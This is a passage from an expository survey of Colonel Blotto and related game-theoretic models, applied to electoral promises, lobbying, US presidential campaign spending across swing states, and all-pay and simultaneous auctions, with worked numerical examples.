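If 40 per cent of voters are completely loyal and the parties know who they are, neither party has any reason to promise them anything. The other 60 per cent then share the whole budget, with offers of up to €3,333, and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.6. Lizzeri also finds that partisan voters lose out. Loyal voters gain from keeping their loyalty private, because parties that can't tell who is loyal have to make offers to everyone. The coefficient then goes back to 1/3.

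In a large electorate, a party that can win at most 40 per cent of the votes is certain to lose a two-party plurality election, whatever it promises. The results for unequal parties are therefore more informative about proportional systems, in which every extra vote can bring seats, than about contests for a single office.

### Does public spending look like this?

The model predicts that parties will treat identical voters differently, purely by chance, and that no party will have a platform it can safely announce first.

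There is good evidence that politicians favour some voters over others. In Brazil's legislative elections, each voter names one candidate from a party's list, and the candidates with the most votes take the party's seats. Myerson cites the political scientist Barry Ames, who found that candidates built narrow, separate bases of support and that this weakened the parties' common programmes. Cox's threshold predicts this, because candidates on the same list compete under a rule that counts only each voter's first choice.

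The favours usually seem to follow a pattern, however. Dahlberg and Johansson (2002) studied environmental grants that the Swedish government gave to municipalities before the 1998 election, and found that the money went mainly to regions with many swing voters. Chaturvedi and Das (2018), in *Group Size and Political Representation Under Alternate Electoral Systems*, studied 438 minority groups in 102 democracies. Medium-sized minorities had the most representation in national government under majoritarian rules, while a group's size made no clear difference under proportional rules. In both studies, the favoured groups differed from the others in identifiable ways. This fits a model with different kinds of voters better than one in which parties draw lots among identical voters, although researchers looking for patterns would not easily notice a lottery.

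Myerson's comparison of voting rules also implies that changing the rule should change what candidates promise. Ranked-choice voting, now spreading in the United States, offers a rough test, because a candidate can benefit from being a voter's second choice. Buisseret and Prato (2024), in *Politics Transformed?*, report that most American studies have found little effect, with only a slight fall in negative campaigning and no change in ideological extremism. These studies measure tone and ideology rather than promises of money, so they test the theory only indirectly.

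Buisseret and Prato's own model offers one possible reason the effect might be small. Suppose a district has one group of Democrats and two smaller groups of Republicans, moderate and conservative, who together form a majority. Under plurality voting, the moderate Republican has to campaign broadly to keep the majority from splitting. Under ranked-choice voting, she can concentrate on her own group and count on the conservatives' second choices if their candidate is eliminated. The reform then encourages narrower promises. Myerson's model can't produce this result because its voters are identical and have no such loyalties.

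The second prediction fits real elections less well. If voters just took the best offer, a party that had to announce its plans first would lose nearly every vote to a rival who could respond to them. Governments often have to go first because their budgets are public long before an election, yet they are regularly re-elected. Opposition parties also tend to keep most of a popular benefit and add to it, instead of taking it from one group to pay everyone else slightly more.

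### Objections and replies

Laws pay people by age, region, occupation or number of children, so parties can at most choose among categories, not make a separate promise to every voter. The theory still works if each category is a battlefield. With three equal groups and the hemisphere strategy, the Gini coefficient averages 0.29, not much less than with a huge number of voters. But a group with more than half the voters would get the whole budget, so the result depends heavily on how the law defines the groups. Boyer and colleagues point out that campaigns increasingly target individuals, but they are describing persuasion, and it is much easier to send someone a personal message than to write a personal tax rate into law.

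Voters also care about more than money. The discount in the previous examples accounts for this only if parties know how much each voter leans. If they are unsure, a slightly better offer makes a vote more likely but not certain, and a fixed plan can be safe, as under the lottery rule. *Distributive politics* (Osborne, 2025) shows that if each voter values an extra euro less as they get richer, and if an equilibrium exists, both candidates propose the same distribution.

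For example, suppose a voter's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the money they receive, and the chance of winning their vote rises in proportion to the gain in satisfaction. If half the voters respond three times as strongly as the others, each party offers €1,500 to everyone in the responsive half and €500 to everyone else. The offers are still unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.25, but identical voters now get the same offer and neither party needs to hide its plan. This version fits the Swedish grants better than Myerson's does. The two models disagree because Myerson assumes parties know exactly what will win each vote. Parties surely know less than that, even with modern data, which weakens the case for his prediction that promises are random but not for his prediction that they are unequal.

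Parties may break their promises, but voters don't seem to assume that they will. Elinder, Jordahl and Poutvaara (2015) studied two Swedish reforms that affected parents of young children, and found that parents changed their votes in response to the promises made before the election rather than to the reforms once they took effect. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, examined more than 20,000 pledges in 12 countries and found that parties in government carried out more of them than people commonly believe.

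If voters discount both parties' promises equally, they still compare the two offers in the same way, so the equilibrium is unchanged. A party that voters trust less is in the same position as one they like less, and it should make larger promises to fewer people. Doubt has a different effect if voters believe modest promises but not large ones. For example, if nobody believes an offer above €1,500, each party in equilibrium promises exactly €1,500 to a random half of the voters and an amount drawn uniformly between €0 and €1,000 to the other half. The Gini coefficient falls only from 0.33 to 0.29.

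## Campaign money, states and vote buying

Parties spend campaign money before the election, but pay for their promises to voters only after taking office. They divide the money among states, districts or legislators, and usually need to win a majority of them. The solutions in earlier sections assume that players maximise the total value of what they win, and can fail when the goal is a majority.

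### Two lobbyists and a legislature

Young studied the simplest case. Two lobbyists with equal budgets make secret offers to the members of a legislature or committee. One wants a measure to pass and the other wants it to fail. Each member sides with the higher bidder, and a coin toss settles equal offers. Young ignored the cost of the bribes because the lobbyists value winning far more than the money.

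The voting rule determines who has the advantage. If one voter decides alone, both lobbyists spend everything on that voter.

If two or more voters can each veto the measure, B always wins. Suppose each lobbyist has 100 units and voters 1 and 2 hold vetoes. B picks a random amount x between 0 and 100, offers x to voter 1 and offers 100 − x to voter 2. A must at least match both offers, but only one division of A's 100 units does that, and A has no chance of choosing it. A lobbyist trying to stop a resolution in the UN Security Council, where five members hold vetoes, would have this advantage over an equally rich opponent.

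If exactly one voter has a veto but can't pass the measure alone, the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Suppose the measure needs voter 1 and at least one of voters 2 and 3. B has a long list of possible plans, each closer than the last to spending everything on voter 1:

| B's plan | Offers to voter 1 with which A can pass the measure |
|---|---|
| (90, 5, 5) | 90 to 95 |
| (97, 1.5, 1.5) | 97 to 98.5 |
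| (99, 0.5, 0.5) | 99 to 99.5 |

To beat the first plan, for example, A must offer voter 1 at least 90 units and still have 5 left for one of the others. B can extend the list forever without the ranges overlapping.

Suppose an equilibrium exists in which A succeeds with probability p. B can't gain by switching to any plan on the list, so A must succeed against each of those plans with probability at least p. A's offer to voter 1 must then fall into each range with probability at least p. There are infinitely many separate ranges, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so p must be zero.

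But A can do better than zero. If B sometimes keeps units back from voter 1, A can choose a division at random from all the possible ones and will sometimes outbid B on voter 1 and on whichever of the other two B offered less. If B always spends everything on voter 1, A can do the same, and the coin tosses then give A a 3/8 chance. Since p can be neither zero nor positive, no equilibrium exists.

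B still has a large advantage. If B picks one of the three plans in the table with equal chances, A succeeds at most a third of the time. With ten such plans, A succeeds at most a tenth of the time. B can get as close to certain victory as it likes but can't reach it.

### What a vote is worth

Young also used the lobbyists' average offers to measure each voter's power. If four voters have 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and 3 votes are enough to win, the large voter receives half the money on average. That voter also has half the power by two standard measures, the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf values. The three measures differ for the first section's five voters, who have 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes. The large voter gets about 56 per cent of the lobbyists' money, but has 60 per cent of the power by Shapley–Shubik and 64 per cent by Banzhaf.

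The large voter's share falls if one lobbyist is much richer. Suppose A has 100 units and B wants to be certain of blocking the measure. B can offer the large voter slightly more than 75 units and each small voter slightly more than 25. Every set of voters that could pass the measure then costs A more than 100 units. B needs about 175 units, and the large voter gets 43 per cent of them, which matches its share of the votes.

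A rich lobbyist therefore needs less money to guarantee the best outcome under majority rule than under the total-value objective. Guaranteeing a win on all n equal battlefields takes about n times the opponent's budget, but guaranteeing a majority takes less than twice the opponent's budget if n is odd. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2013) give the majority threshold in *Competition for a Majority* and credit it to Daniel Diermeier and Roger Myerson. It is 1.5 times the opponent's budget with three voters, 1.67 times with five and 1.98 times with 101.

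Young conjectured that the case of a single veto is the only one without an equilibrium. Barelli and colleagues studied weighted majority votes in which no voter holds half the votes or more and no group holds exactly half. They proved that every such game has a value for any two budgets, and that the value doesn't depend on how ties are settled. An equilibrium exists under a suitable tie-breaking rule, but may not exist if ties are settled by coin toss. For example, suppose there are three equal voters and the budgets are 150 and 100. If the richer side offers 50 to each voter, the poorer side can match two of the offers and win both tosses a quarter of the time. The richer side can make its probability of winning arbitrarily close to 1, but can't guarantee a win.

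### The 3/2's rule

In a US presidential election, each state has a number of electoral votes, and a candidate needs a majority of the 538. In every state except Maine and Nebraska, the candidate with the most votes takes all the state's electoral votes. Politicians had long believed that this made large states the best targets, and *Resource Allocation in Presidential Campaign*, a study of the 1976 race, notes that mathematical work on voting power in the 1960s and 1970s supported this belief.

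In *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning*, Brams and Davis (1974) proposed that candidates should divide their resources in proportion to the 3/2 power of each state's electoral votes, so a state with four times as many electoral votes gets eight times as much. They concluded that this makes voters in the largest states up to three times as attractive to campaigns as voters in small ones.

The formula depends on how spending wins votes. Suppose A spends x in a state and B spends y. Each undecided voter there then chooses A with probability

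p = x/(x + y),

independently of the others, and the committed voters split evenly. With n undecided voters, A's share of them varies around p with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). When the two sides spend equally, one more unit from A raises A's chance of carrying the state by about

0.2·√n/x.

Vote shares are more predictable in a larger electorate, so a small lead among its voters is more likely to decide the state. If the state has v electoral votes, the extra unit earns A about 0.2·v√n/x electoral votes on average. When a candidate can't gain by moving money between states, this figure is the same in every state, so spending x is proportional to v√n. If the number of undecided voters, n, is proportional to v, then x is proportional to v to the power 3/2.

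Under the winner-takes-battlefield rule, this plan is as easy to beat as any other fixed plan. Suppose three states have 16, 9 and 9 electoral votes and each candidate has 118 units. Under the 3/2's rule, A spends 64, 27 and 27. If B spends 65, 53 and 0, B wins the first two states and 25 of the 34 electoral votes. Under Brams and Davis's assumptions, the result depends on the number of undecided voters:

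| Undecided voters in the three states | B's average electoral votes, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| 16, 9 and 9 | 15.8 |
| 1,600, 900 and 900 | about 19 |
| 1,600,000, 900,000 and 900,000 | 25 |

With only a few undecided voters, B's extra unit in the large state makes almost no difference. B gains too little in the second state to make up for losing the third, so B would do better to copy A and average 17. With 1.6 million undecided voters, the extra unit wins B the large state almost every time. A candidate's chance of winning a state then rises so steeply with spending that the contest is nearly the classic Blotto game, and A's plan is safe only against tiny changes in B's spending.

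Undecided voters in a state watch the same debates and hear the same news, so they tend to move together rather than decide independently. A large electorate may therefore be no more predictable than a small one. If so, √n drops out of the formula, and spending should be proportional to electoral votes, without the extra bias towards large states. The chance of winning a state still changes gradually with spending, even with millions of voters.

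### Large states or close states?

The 3/2's rule also assumes that every state is evenly balanced before the campaign starts. Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975), in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, tested the rule against records of candidates' trips and estimates of the time they spent in each state. They concluded that much of the apparent support for the rule arose because candidates went to close states, and a state's size was correlated with how close its race was. Some bias towards large states remained, however.

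Brams and Davis replied in a comment. Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975) wrote in *Rejoinder to 'Comment' by S. J. Brams and M. D. Davis* that the two had taken the main criticism to be that the rule reflected a pattern in the data and had no basis in theory. The rule does follow from its assumptions, but the test was whether candidates behave as it predicts. A rule that ignores how close the race is in each state can't explain why candidates skip a large state where one party is far ahead.

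### Seats or a majority

The choice between total value and a majority also matters in legislative elections, where the battlefields are districts. *The Swing Ratio and Game Theory* (1972) applies the total-value version to two parties with unequal resources. If a party's share of the resources equals its share of the votes, the model predicts a swing ratio of 2 in a close election, so each extra percentage point of votes brings two points of seats. Roberson's later formula gives the same result. A party with 52 per cent of the resources faces an opponent with b = 48/52 times as much, so it wins 1 − b/2, or about 54 per cent, of the seats. The lowest of the ratios measured in real elections was also about 2.

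In *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, Snyder (1989) compared parties that maximise their expected number of seats with parties that maximise their chance of winning a majority. Snyder found that the two goals can lead to qualitatively different behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that there are three districts and that, when the parties spend equally, A wins each of the first two with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.2. The win chances follow the gradual rule from the section on armies, with m = 1. A party that spends 1 per cent more in any district then raises its chance there by 0.16 percentage points. Parties that want as many seats as possible therefore spend a third of their money in each district.

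If the parties want a majority, a district matters only when the other two split between A and B. The probabilities are

- 0.8·0.8 + 0.2·0.2 = 0.68 for each district that leans to A;
- 2·0.8·0.2 = 0.32 for the district that leans to B.

Each party then spends about 40 per cent of its money in each of A's districts and 19 per cent in B's. The party that is behind has to compete in the other's districts, because it can't reach a majority without winning there. Each party has a safe fixed plan in this example, so neither needs to randomise.

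Money in the 2024 US House races went mainly to close districts, as expected under either goal. According to *Cycle in Review* (2024), a report by AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, toss-up races drew an average of $35 million in advertising, and races leaning to one party drew an average of $20 million. Only 34 of the 435 races reached $20 million.

### The states that could decide the election

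Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, modelled candidates who maximise their chance of winning the presidency when forecasts of each state's vote are uncertain. A visit is most useful in a state that is likely to be nearly tied and, at the same time, to decide the national result with its electoral votes. Safe states are unlikely to be nearly tied, and a state that would be close only in a landslide is unlikely to decide the national result.

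The model's equilibrium visits had a correlation of 0.9 with the candidates' actual visits across states in both 2000 and 2004. The model accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation between states, a much better fit than the 3/2's rule could give. But part of the fit comes from the many states that get almost no visits in either the model or the actual campaigns, so the correlation is weaker evidence about how candidates divide their time among the close states.

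The model also fits changes over time. Strömberg's *The Electoral College* (2024) shows that in 1976 California received 12 per cent of candidate visits and New York 10 per cent, more than any other states. By 2020 both had become safely Democratic and received no visits, while Florida and Pennsylvania received the most. Inequality in visits per voter, measured by the Gini coefficient, more than doubled between the two elections. The pandemic reduced travel in 2020, but inequality had been nearly as high in 2016. Strömberg attributes the increase to more states leaning heavily to one party and to better polls, which make those states easier to identify early.

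Visits are unequal across states mainly because the winner of a state takes all its electoral votes. The inequality would be virtually the same if electoral votes were proportional to the number of voters, without the extra votes that small states receive. In a national popular vote, candidates would still look for undecided voters, but those voters are spread more evenly across the country.

The close states also change from one election to the next. The table shows counts of campaign events held after the party conventions, compiled by National Popular Vote, a group that wants to replace the current electoral system.

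| State | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 40 | 5 | 54 | 47 | 62 |
| Ohio | 62 | 73 | 48 | 13 | 0 |
| Florida | 46 | 40 | 71 | 31 | 0 |
| North Carolina | 15 | 3 | 55 | 25 | 40 |
| Michigan | 10 | 1 | 22 | 21 | 45 |
| Wisconsin | 8 | 18 | 14 | 18 | 37 |

Thirteen states had 93 per cent of the 1,426 campaign events in these five elections, and 19 states had none. The numbers vary a great deal, but they aren't random in the way a Blotto player's allocations are. For example, both parties left Ohio and Florida after those states had moved towards the Republicans.

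### The seven states of 2024

In July 2004, newspapers were still reporting that 21 states were in play, according to a press quotation at the start of *In Play* (Merolla, Munger and Tofias, 2005), a commentary on that year's campaign strategies. In 2024, seven states were in play. They had a little under a fifth of the US population but hosted 246 of the 262 campaign events, or 94 per cent, according to National Popular Vote's *Almost All (94%) of 2024 Presidential Campaign was Concentrated on 7 States*. The count, from *Presidential campaign events in 2024* (Otis, 2024), covers every event with a major-party candidate for president or vice president between the conventions and Election Day.

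After Joe Biden left the race on 21 July, advertisers spent $2.4 billion on the presidential election, $1.89 billion of it in the same seven states. The table compares AdImpact's figures for each state with two ways of dividing the same total.

| State | Electoral votes | Actual spending ($ million) | Under the 3/2's rule | In proportion to electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 513 | 446 | 387 |
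| Michigan | 15 | 358 | 313 | 306 |
| Georgia | 16 | 283 | 345 | 326 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 229 | 170 | 204 |
| North Carolina | 16 | 210 | 345 | 326 |
| Arizona | 11 | 192 | 197 | 224 |
| Nevada | 6 | 110 | 79 | 122 |

The two rules do equally well. The errors add up to about $400 million for each, and neither explains why Wisconsin received more than North Carolina. Seven states are too few to settle the exponent, and the price of television time also varies between markets. The 3/2's rule fails outside the seven states, as it would have given California, with 54 electoral votes, nearly five times as much as Pennsylvania.

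Presidents seem to distribute favours in a similar pattern where they have direct control. Strömberg cites studies of thousands of disaster declarations, which found that presidents systematically favoured close states after a 1988 law widened their powers. Research on the 2018 tariffs found that they favoured industries concentrated in politically competitive areas. The evidence on overall federal spending is mixed, perhaps because Congress decides most of it.

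### Why campaigns don't look random

Campaigns don't follow the randomised strategies of the classic game. After 21 July 2024, Democratic advertisers accounted for 59 per cent of presidential spending, so the Republicans spent about 70 cents for every Democratic dollar. In a Blotto game with seven equal states, the Republicans would have contested about five, chosen at random, and won between two and three. Instead, both parties campaigned in all seven swing states, and the Republican, Donald Trump, won them all.

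The main reason campaigns are predictable is that most states start with a large lead for one party. In the classic game, a player must worry about every battlefield left empty because the opponent can take it with a single unit. But a Democrat who spends heavily in Wyoming while the Republican spends nothing will still lose the state. According to Strömberg, candidates can hope to move support by only a few per cent. They can therefore safely ignore any state with a larger gap, and polls show both parties which states those are.

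In the close states, the chance of winning rises gradually with spending, so a campaign loses little by revealing its plan. Secrecy would be hard to keep anyway, because rivals can watch rallies and television advertisements as they happen. *Blotto Politics* treats information as the central issue. In its model of the Electoral College, one party may have a head start in a state, and the party that spends more after adjusting for that head start wins the state. The paper compares three situations: one party knows the other's plan, both reveal their spending gradually, or neither knows the other's spending. Only the third resembles a Blotto game, and real campaigns are closer to the second.

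Choosing at random may still be useful for decisions that a rival can't answer in time, such as where to hold the last rallies. Slate described George W. Bush and John Kerry's travel in 2004 as a Blotto game in which each wanted to visit two of three large states more often than the other did. If the states were equally likely to tip either way, only mixed strategies could be in equilibrium. The article didn't consider that the candidates could respond to each other over several rounds.

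It is harder to tell whether campaigns divide their resources well. In 2016, *Team first to solve well-known game theory scenario* proposed using earlier results and spending in each state to check whether the candidates were using their best strategies. *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting* (2024) made a similar comparison for the 2008 and 2020 elections. It found that the best reply to either party's actual strategy was to concentrate on fewer states and accept worse chances in the others. It also found that campaigns should compete for undecided voters even in states where the opponent has many more committed supporters.

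Such a reply is calculated against a plan that is known and fixed. During a campaign, the other party would see the money moving and could move its own in response. The finding therefore shows that the parties' plans had a weakness, but not that a rival could have exploited it. The finding also depends on the assumed link between spending and votes, which is hard to measure because both parties spend most where they expect the closest results.

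## Simultaneous auctions and bidding under a budget

Each battlefield in a Blotto game is an all-pay auction, with troops or campaign money as the bids, because players don't get back what they bid on a battlefield they lose. The budget links the auctions, because a player can't use the same unit in two of them. Economists had solved the single all-pay auction well before Roberson solved Blotto in 2006, and it explains many of the odds in earlier sections. The comparison also helps in analysing sales where bidders keep the money they don't spend, or pay only if they win.

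### One prize

Suppose a prize is worth 40 to A and 20 to B, and each knows both values. They bid in secret, the higher bid wins, and both pay what they bid. If A always bid some amount below 20, B would bid slightly more. If A always bid 20, B would bid nothing, and A would then do better with a much smaller bid. So both have to choose their bids at random, as in Blotto.

Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied contests of this kind for political favours. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, credit them with the equilibrium for two bidders, which is unique:

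- A's bid is uniform between 0 and 20;
- B bids 0 with probability 1/2, and otherwise an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 20.

If B bids y, it wins with probability y/20, so its average profit is 20·(y/20) − y = 0. If A bids x, it wins with probability 1/2 + x/40, so its average profit is 40·(1/2 + x/40) − x = 20. A bid of 20 already wins for certain, so bidding more only means paying more, and neither bidder can improve its average profit.

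B has to bid nothing half the time because A can secure a profit of almost 20 by bidding slightly more than 20, the most B will ever bid. Every other bid A uses must earn as much, including bids close to zero, which win only when B bids nothing. The prize is worth 40 to A, so those bids earn about 20 on average only if B bids nothing half the time.

For any two values V_A ≥ V_B, A's bid is uniform between 0 and V_B. B bids 0 with probability 1 − V_B/V_A and otherwise copies A. The average bids are

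V_B/2 for A, and V_B²/(2V_A) for B.

In the example, the average bids are 10 and 5, so whoever collects them gets 15 on average, less than the prize is worth to either bidder. Hillman and Riley used such results to explain why few people compete for political favours and why they spend so little compared with what the favours are worth.

With more than two bidders, the outcome depends on ties between their values. If all the values differ, only the two bidders with the highest values bid. If several bidders tie for second place, Baye and colleagues found infinitely many equilibria, which raise different amounts of money. In their main example, several firms lobby a regulator for a monopoly and a consumer group lobbies against it. The group has more to gain than any one firm, because a monopoly costs consumers more than it earns the monopolist. Suppose the monopoly is worth 20 to a firm and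 preventing it is worth 40 to the group. If one firm lobbies, the regulator receives 15 on average. If two firms lobby and use the same bidding strategy, the regulator receives only about 14.5, because the group bids less. This complication doesn't arise in a Blotto game, which has two players on every battlefield.

### The budget as a price

The budget gives each unit a value λ, so a battlefield worth v becomes a single all-pay auction for a prize worth v/λ units of the budget (see the section on equal budgets).

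The two players agree on v, but the weaker player has fewer units, so each one is more precious and λ is higher. The same battlefield is therefore a smaller prize to the weaker player. Take the earlier example with 100 units against 50 on ten battlefields, and count each battlefield as worth 1. Let V_A and V_B be the prize as each player measures it. The average bids on ten battlefields have to use up the budgets, so

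10 · V_B/2 = 100, which gives V_B = 20;
10 · V_B²/(2V_A) = 50, which gives V_A = 40.

These are the values from the single auction above, and its solution gives exactly the odds in Roberson's.

A's λ is 1/40 of a battlefield per unit, and B's is 1/20. Each λ is also what the player would gain from one more unit. With 51 units, B would win 2.55 battlefields on average instead of 2.5, and with 101 units A would win about 1/40 of a battlefield more. B's zero profit in the auction means only that the 2.5 battlefields it wins on average, valued at 20 units each, are worth the 50 units it bids.

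For any budgets, V_B/V_A equals b, which is why B leaves a battlefield empty with probability 1 − b.

Bidders in real auctions usually value the objects differently. For this case, Bichler and Ghosh give a quick way to test a condition under which both players can always fit the auction bids into their budgets. If the condition holds, the same method computes an exact equilibrium.

As with the Lotto solution, these odds work in Blotto only if a coupling exists. If B had only 15 units against 100, no coupling would exist, because the auction solution would sometimes require B to make a single bid of nearly 20.

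### When unspent money is kept

A company that enters ten research races, or a lobbyist interested in ten bills, can keep whatever it doesn't spend. Kvasov (2007), in *Contests with limited resources*, analysed this kind of contest for two players with equal, limited budgets, and Roberson and Kvasov extended the analysis to unequal budgets. The players bid on n objects at once, each worth v to both of them. They pay their bids whether they win or lose, so a player's profit is the value of the objects won minus the total of that player's bids.

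A euro now has two costs. The bidder loses the euro itself, and can't use it on another object. If the second cost is λ, the full price of a euro is 1 + λ, and each object is a prize worth

v/(1 + λ).

A bidder who doesn't want to spend the whole budget has a λ of zero. The table shows what happens with ten objects when A has €100 and B has €50.

| Value of each object | A spends | B spends | Objects B wins, on average | A's profit | B's profit |
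|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €100 | €50 | 2.5 | €275 | €75 |
| €22.50 | €75 | €50 | 3.33 | €75 | €25 |
| €8 | €40 | €40 | 5 | €0 | €0 |

When each object is worth €40 or more, both players spend everything and bid exactly as in Blotto. When each is worth between €10 and €40, B spends everything but A holds some money back. For example, if each object is worth €22.50, A stops at €75 because another euro would win only a euro's worth of objects on average. Both players then bid as they would in Blotto with budgets of €75 and €50. When each object is worth less than €10, neither budget matters. Each object becomes a separate auction between equal bidders, and neither makes a profit on average.

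The Blotto odds still apply, with each player's actual spending in place of the budget, whenever B's budget is more than 2/n times the smaller of A's budget and the value of one object. This covers some cases that the simple solution to Blotto can't. If B has €15, A has €100 and each object is worth €50, A spends only about €61, so it bids no more than about €12 on any object. B can match that, and wins 1.22 objects on average. B would win an average of 0.67 in Blotto, where A has no reason to hold back.

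Within this range, Roberson and Kvasov proved that the odds for each object are unique. Optimal strategies also remain interchangeable, which is unusual in a game that is not constant-sum.

If B is weaker still, or each object is worth more, the connection to Blotto is looser. When B has €15, A has €100 and each object is worth €100, B still bids as it would in Blotto, on two of the ten objects. But Roberson and Kvasov could no longer show that A has only one optimal set of odds. Budgets of €10.50 and €100 also give a solution with steps, as in Blotto, but the players mix the evenly spaced bids with bids from a continuous range, and who wins a tie then matters.

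The old solution fails completely when A is far richer. In Blotto, a player with at least n times the opponent's budget covers every battlefield and wins them all. Suppose A has €100, B has €5, and ten objects are worth €50 each. A could bid €5 on every object, which would win them all if ties go to A. But B would then bid nothing, and A would be better off saving its money with tiny bids, which B could beat. In Roberson and Kvasov's equilibrium:

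- A bids exactly €5 on nine objects chosen at random, and a random amount between €0 and €5 on the tenth;
- B picks one object at random and bids a random amount between €0 and €5 on it.

B can win only by picking the object that A has bid weakly on, and then it wins only half the time, so on average it wins one object in every twenty games. Those wins are worth €2.50 per game, which is also B's average bid. A pays €47.50 on average and wins almost everything, but it can't deter B completely.

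### A limit on every bid

Roberson and Kvasov present their game as an extension of a single auction in which bidders can't afford to bid as much as they would like. Che and Gale's 1998 article *Caps on Political Lobbying* studies a version of that auction in which neither lobbyist may bid more than a fixed limit.

With a prize worth 40 to A and 20 to B, a limit of 9 makes both lobbyists bid exactly 9, since neither can outbid the other and bidding less means losing. Each wins half the time, so B's profit is 20/2 − 9 = 1. The politician who collects the bids gets 18, compared with 15 when there is no limit. Any limit between 7.5 and 10 raises the total above 15. Without a limit, A's ability to bid high discourages B. The limit removes that ability, and B's bids rise by more than A's fall.

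If the prize's value to each lobbyist matches its value to society, the prize also goes to the wrong lobbyist more often, since A now wins half the time instead of three quarters. Che and Gale point out that private and social values can differ, for example when a company lobbies against a large group of consumers who each hope the others will pay. A limit may help in such cases.

A limit between 10 and 20 changes the bids but not their average total. With a limit of 12, A bids 12 with probability 0.8 and otherwise less than 4. B bids nothing with probability 0.5, 12 with probability 0.4, and less than 4 with probability 0.1. Nobody bids between 4 and 12, because a bidder willing to bid more than 4 does better by bidding 12. The average bids are still 10 for A and 5 for B.

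Che and Gale note that real spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had limited contributions. They don't treat this as proof that the limits raised spending, since other things changed too and donors could get around the limits by giving to parties.

A budget shared across many auctions affects bidding differently from a spending limit in a single auction. Suppose two bidders each value a prize at 20 and have only 9 to spend. In a single auction, both bid 9. With ten such prizes and 90 each, they can move money between prizes, so a rival who anticipates a fixed plan can beat it, as in Blotto. In equilibrium, each bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 18, so the average is still 9. The lobbyists in Young's game must randomise for the same reason.

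### Three objects and a need for two

In most auctions only the winner pays, and bidders may need a combination of objects. The economists Balázs Szentes and Robert Rosenthal analysed such a sale in *Three-object two-bidder simultaneous auctions* (2003). Two bidders submit secret bids on three identical objects at the same time. The higher bidder for each object wins it and pays that bid. Winning at least two objects is worth 2, and winning fewer is worth nothing.

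In their equilibrium, each bidder chooses a point at random on the surface of a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. Its corners are

(0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1),

and the three coordinates of the point are the three bids. A bidder can do the same thing without the geometry:

1. Draw two bids independently, each uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, the third bid is the difference between the first two.
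3. On tails, the third bid is their sum, or 2 minus their sum if the sum is more than 1.

Any two of the three bids are independent and uniformly distributed, but together they limit the third to two equally likely values. For example, if the first two bids are 0.7 and 0.4, the third is 0.3 or 0.9.

Suppose an opponent replies with x, y and z, each between 0 and 1. A bid of x wins its object with probability x and then costs x, so it costs x² on average. The chance of winning both of the first two objects is xy, and similarly for the other pairs. Adding the three pairs counts a clean sweep three times, so if S is the chance of winning all three objects, the average profit is

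2·(xy + xz + yz − 2S) − (x² + y² + z²).

For every point on or inside the tetrahedron this is exactly zero, and outside it is negative.

| Reply | Chance of winning at least two | Average payment | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.16 | 0.68 | −0.36 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |

A bidder using the third reply bids high on one object and low on another, so they often win just one and pay for something that is useless on its own. Auction theorists call this risk the exposure problem. It also occurs in the equilibrium, where one bidder wins all three objects a quarter of the time and the rest of the time the loser buys just one.

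Here one bidder always gets the two objects that make a useful set, so the sale is efficient, and the seller collects 2 on average, the full value of the set. Economists often argue, by contrast, that exposure makes bidders cautious, which leads to inefficient sales and low revenue.

The game looks like Borel's, in which a player also needs two places out of three and each number on its own is uniform. But Borel's three numbers must add up to 1, so nobody can win all three places and only the chance of winning each place matters. Without a budget, a bidder can win all three objects, and the way the bids vary together also matters. If a bidder drew all three bids independently and uniformly, the bidder would have the right chance of winning each object, but an opponent who bid 0.5 on each would make an average profit of 0.25.

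The payment rule changes the size of the bids but not their pattern. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the bidders double every bid. If everyone pays, they square every bid, so 0.7 becomes 0.49. Under each rule, a bid at a given point in the pattern wins equally often and costs the same on average. Borel's budget changes more than the payment rule does, because spending is free up to a total of 1 and impossible beyond that.

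The chopstick auction has a second symmetric equilibrium, although Szentes and Rosenthal (2003) conjectured in *Beyond chopsticks* that it had only one. In the second equilibrium, a bidder draws the first two bids as before and writes them as binary fractions. The third bid has a 1 in every place where the first two differ and a 0 in every place where they agree. If the first two are 0.101 and 0.011 in binary, or 0.625 and 0.375, the third is 0.110, or 0.75. The possible bids form a fractal called the Sierpinski tetrahedron, which resembles Gross and Wagner's snowflakes. It is what remains of a solid tetrahedron after cutting an octahedron out of its middle, then one out of each of the four smaller tetrahedra left, and so on forever.

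*Beyond chopsticks* extends the analysis to majority auctions, in which identical bidders each want to win a given share of the objects, greater than half, and gain nothing from winning more. Szentes and Rosenthal found symmetric equilibria for some of these games, but little is known about the others. The binary method doesn't extend directly to auctions of five objects in which each bidder needs three. Szentes and Rosenthal also doubted that real bidders would learn to play the tetrahedron from experience, because so many replies outside the equilibrium strategy do equally well against it. Separately, Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński found that even calculating a best reply can be very hard when there are many objects.

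### Spectrum licences and other real sales

Government sales of radio-frequency licences share two features with the games above. Mobile carriers have limited budgets, and a licence is often worth more to them when combined with others because they want to cover neighbouring areas. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sells licences in the United States, has not usually used a single round of secret bids. In its simultaneous ascending auction, bidding on all the licences stays open while prices rise, so bidders can respond to one another.

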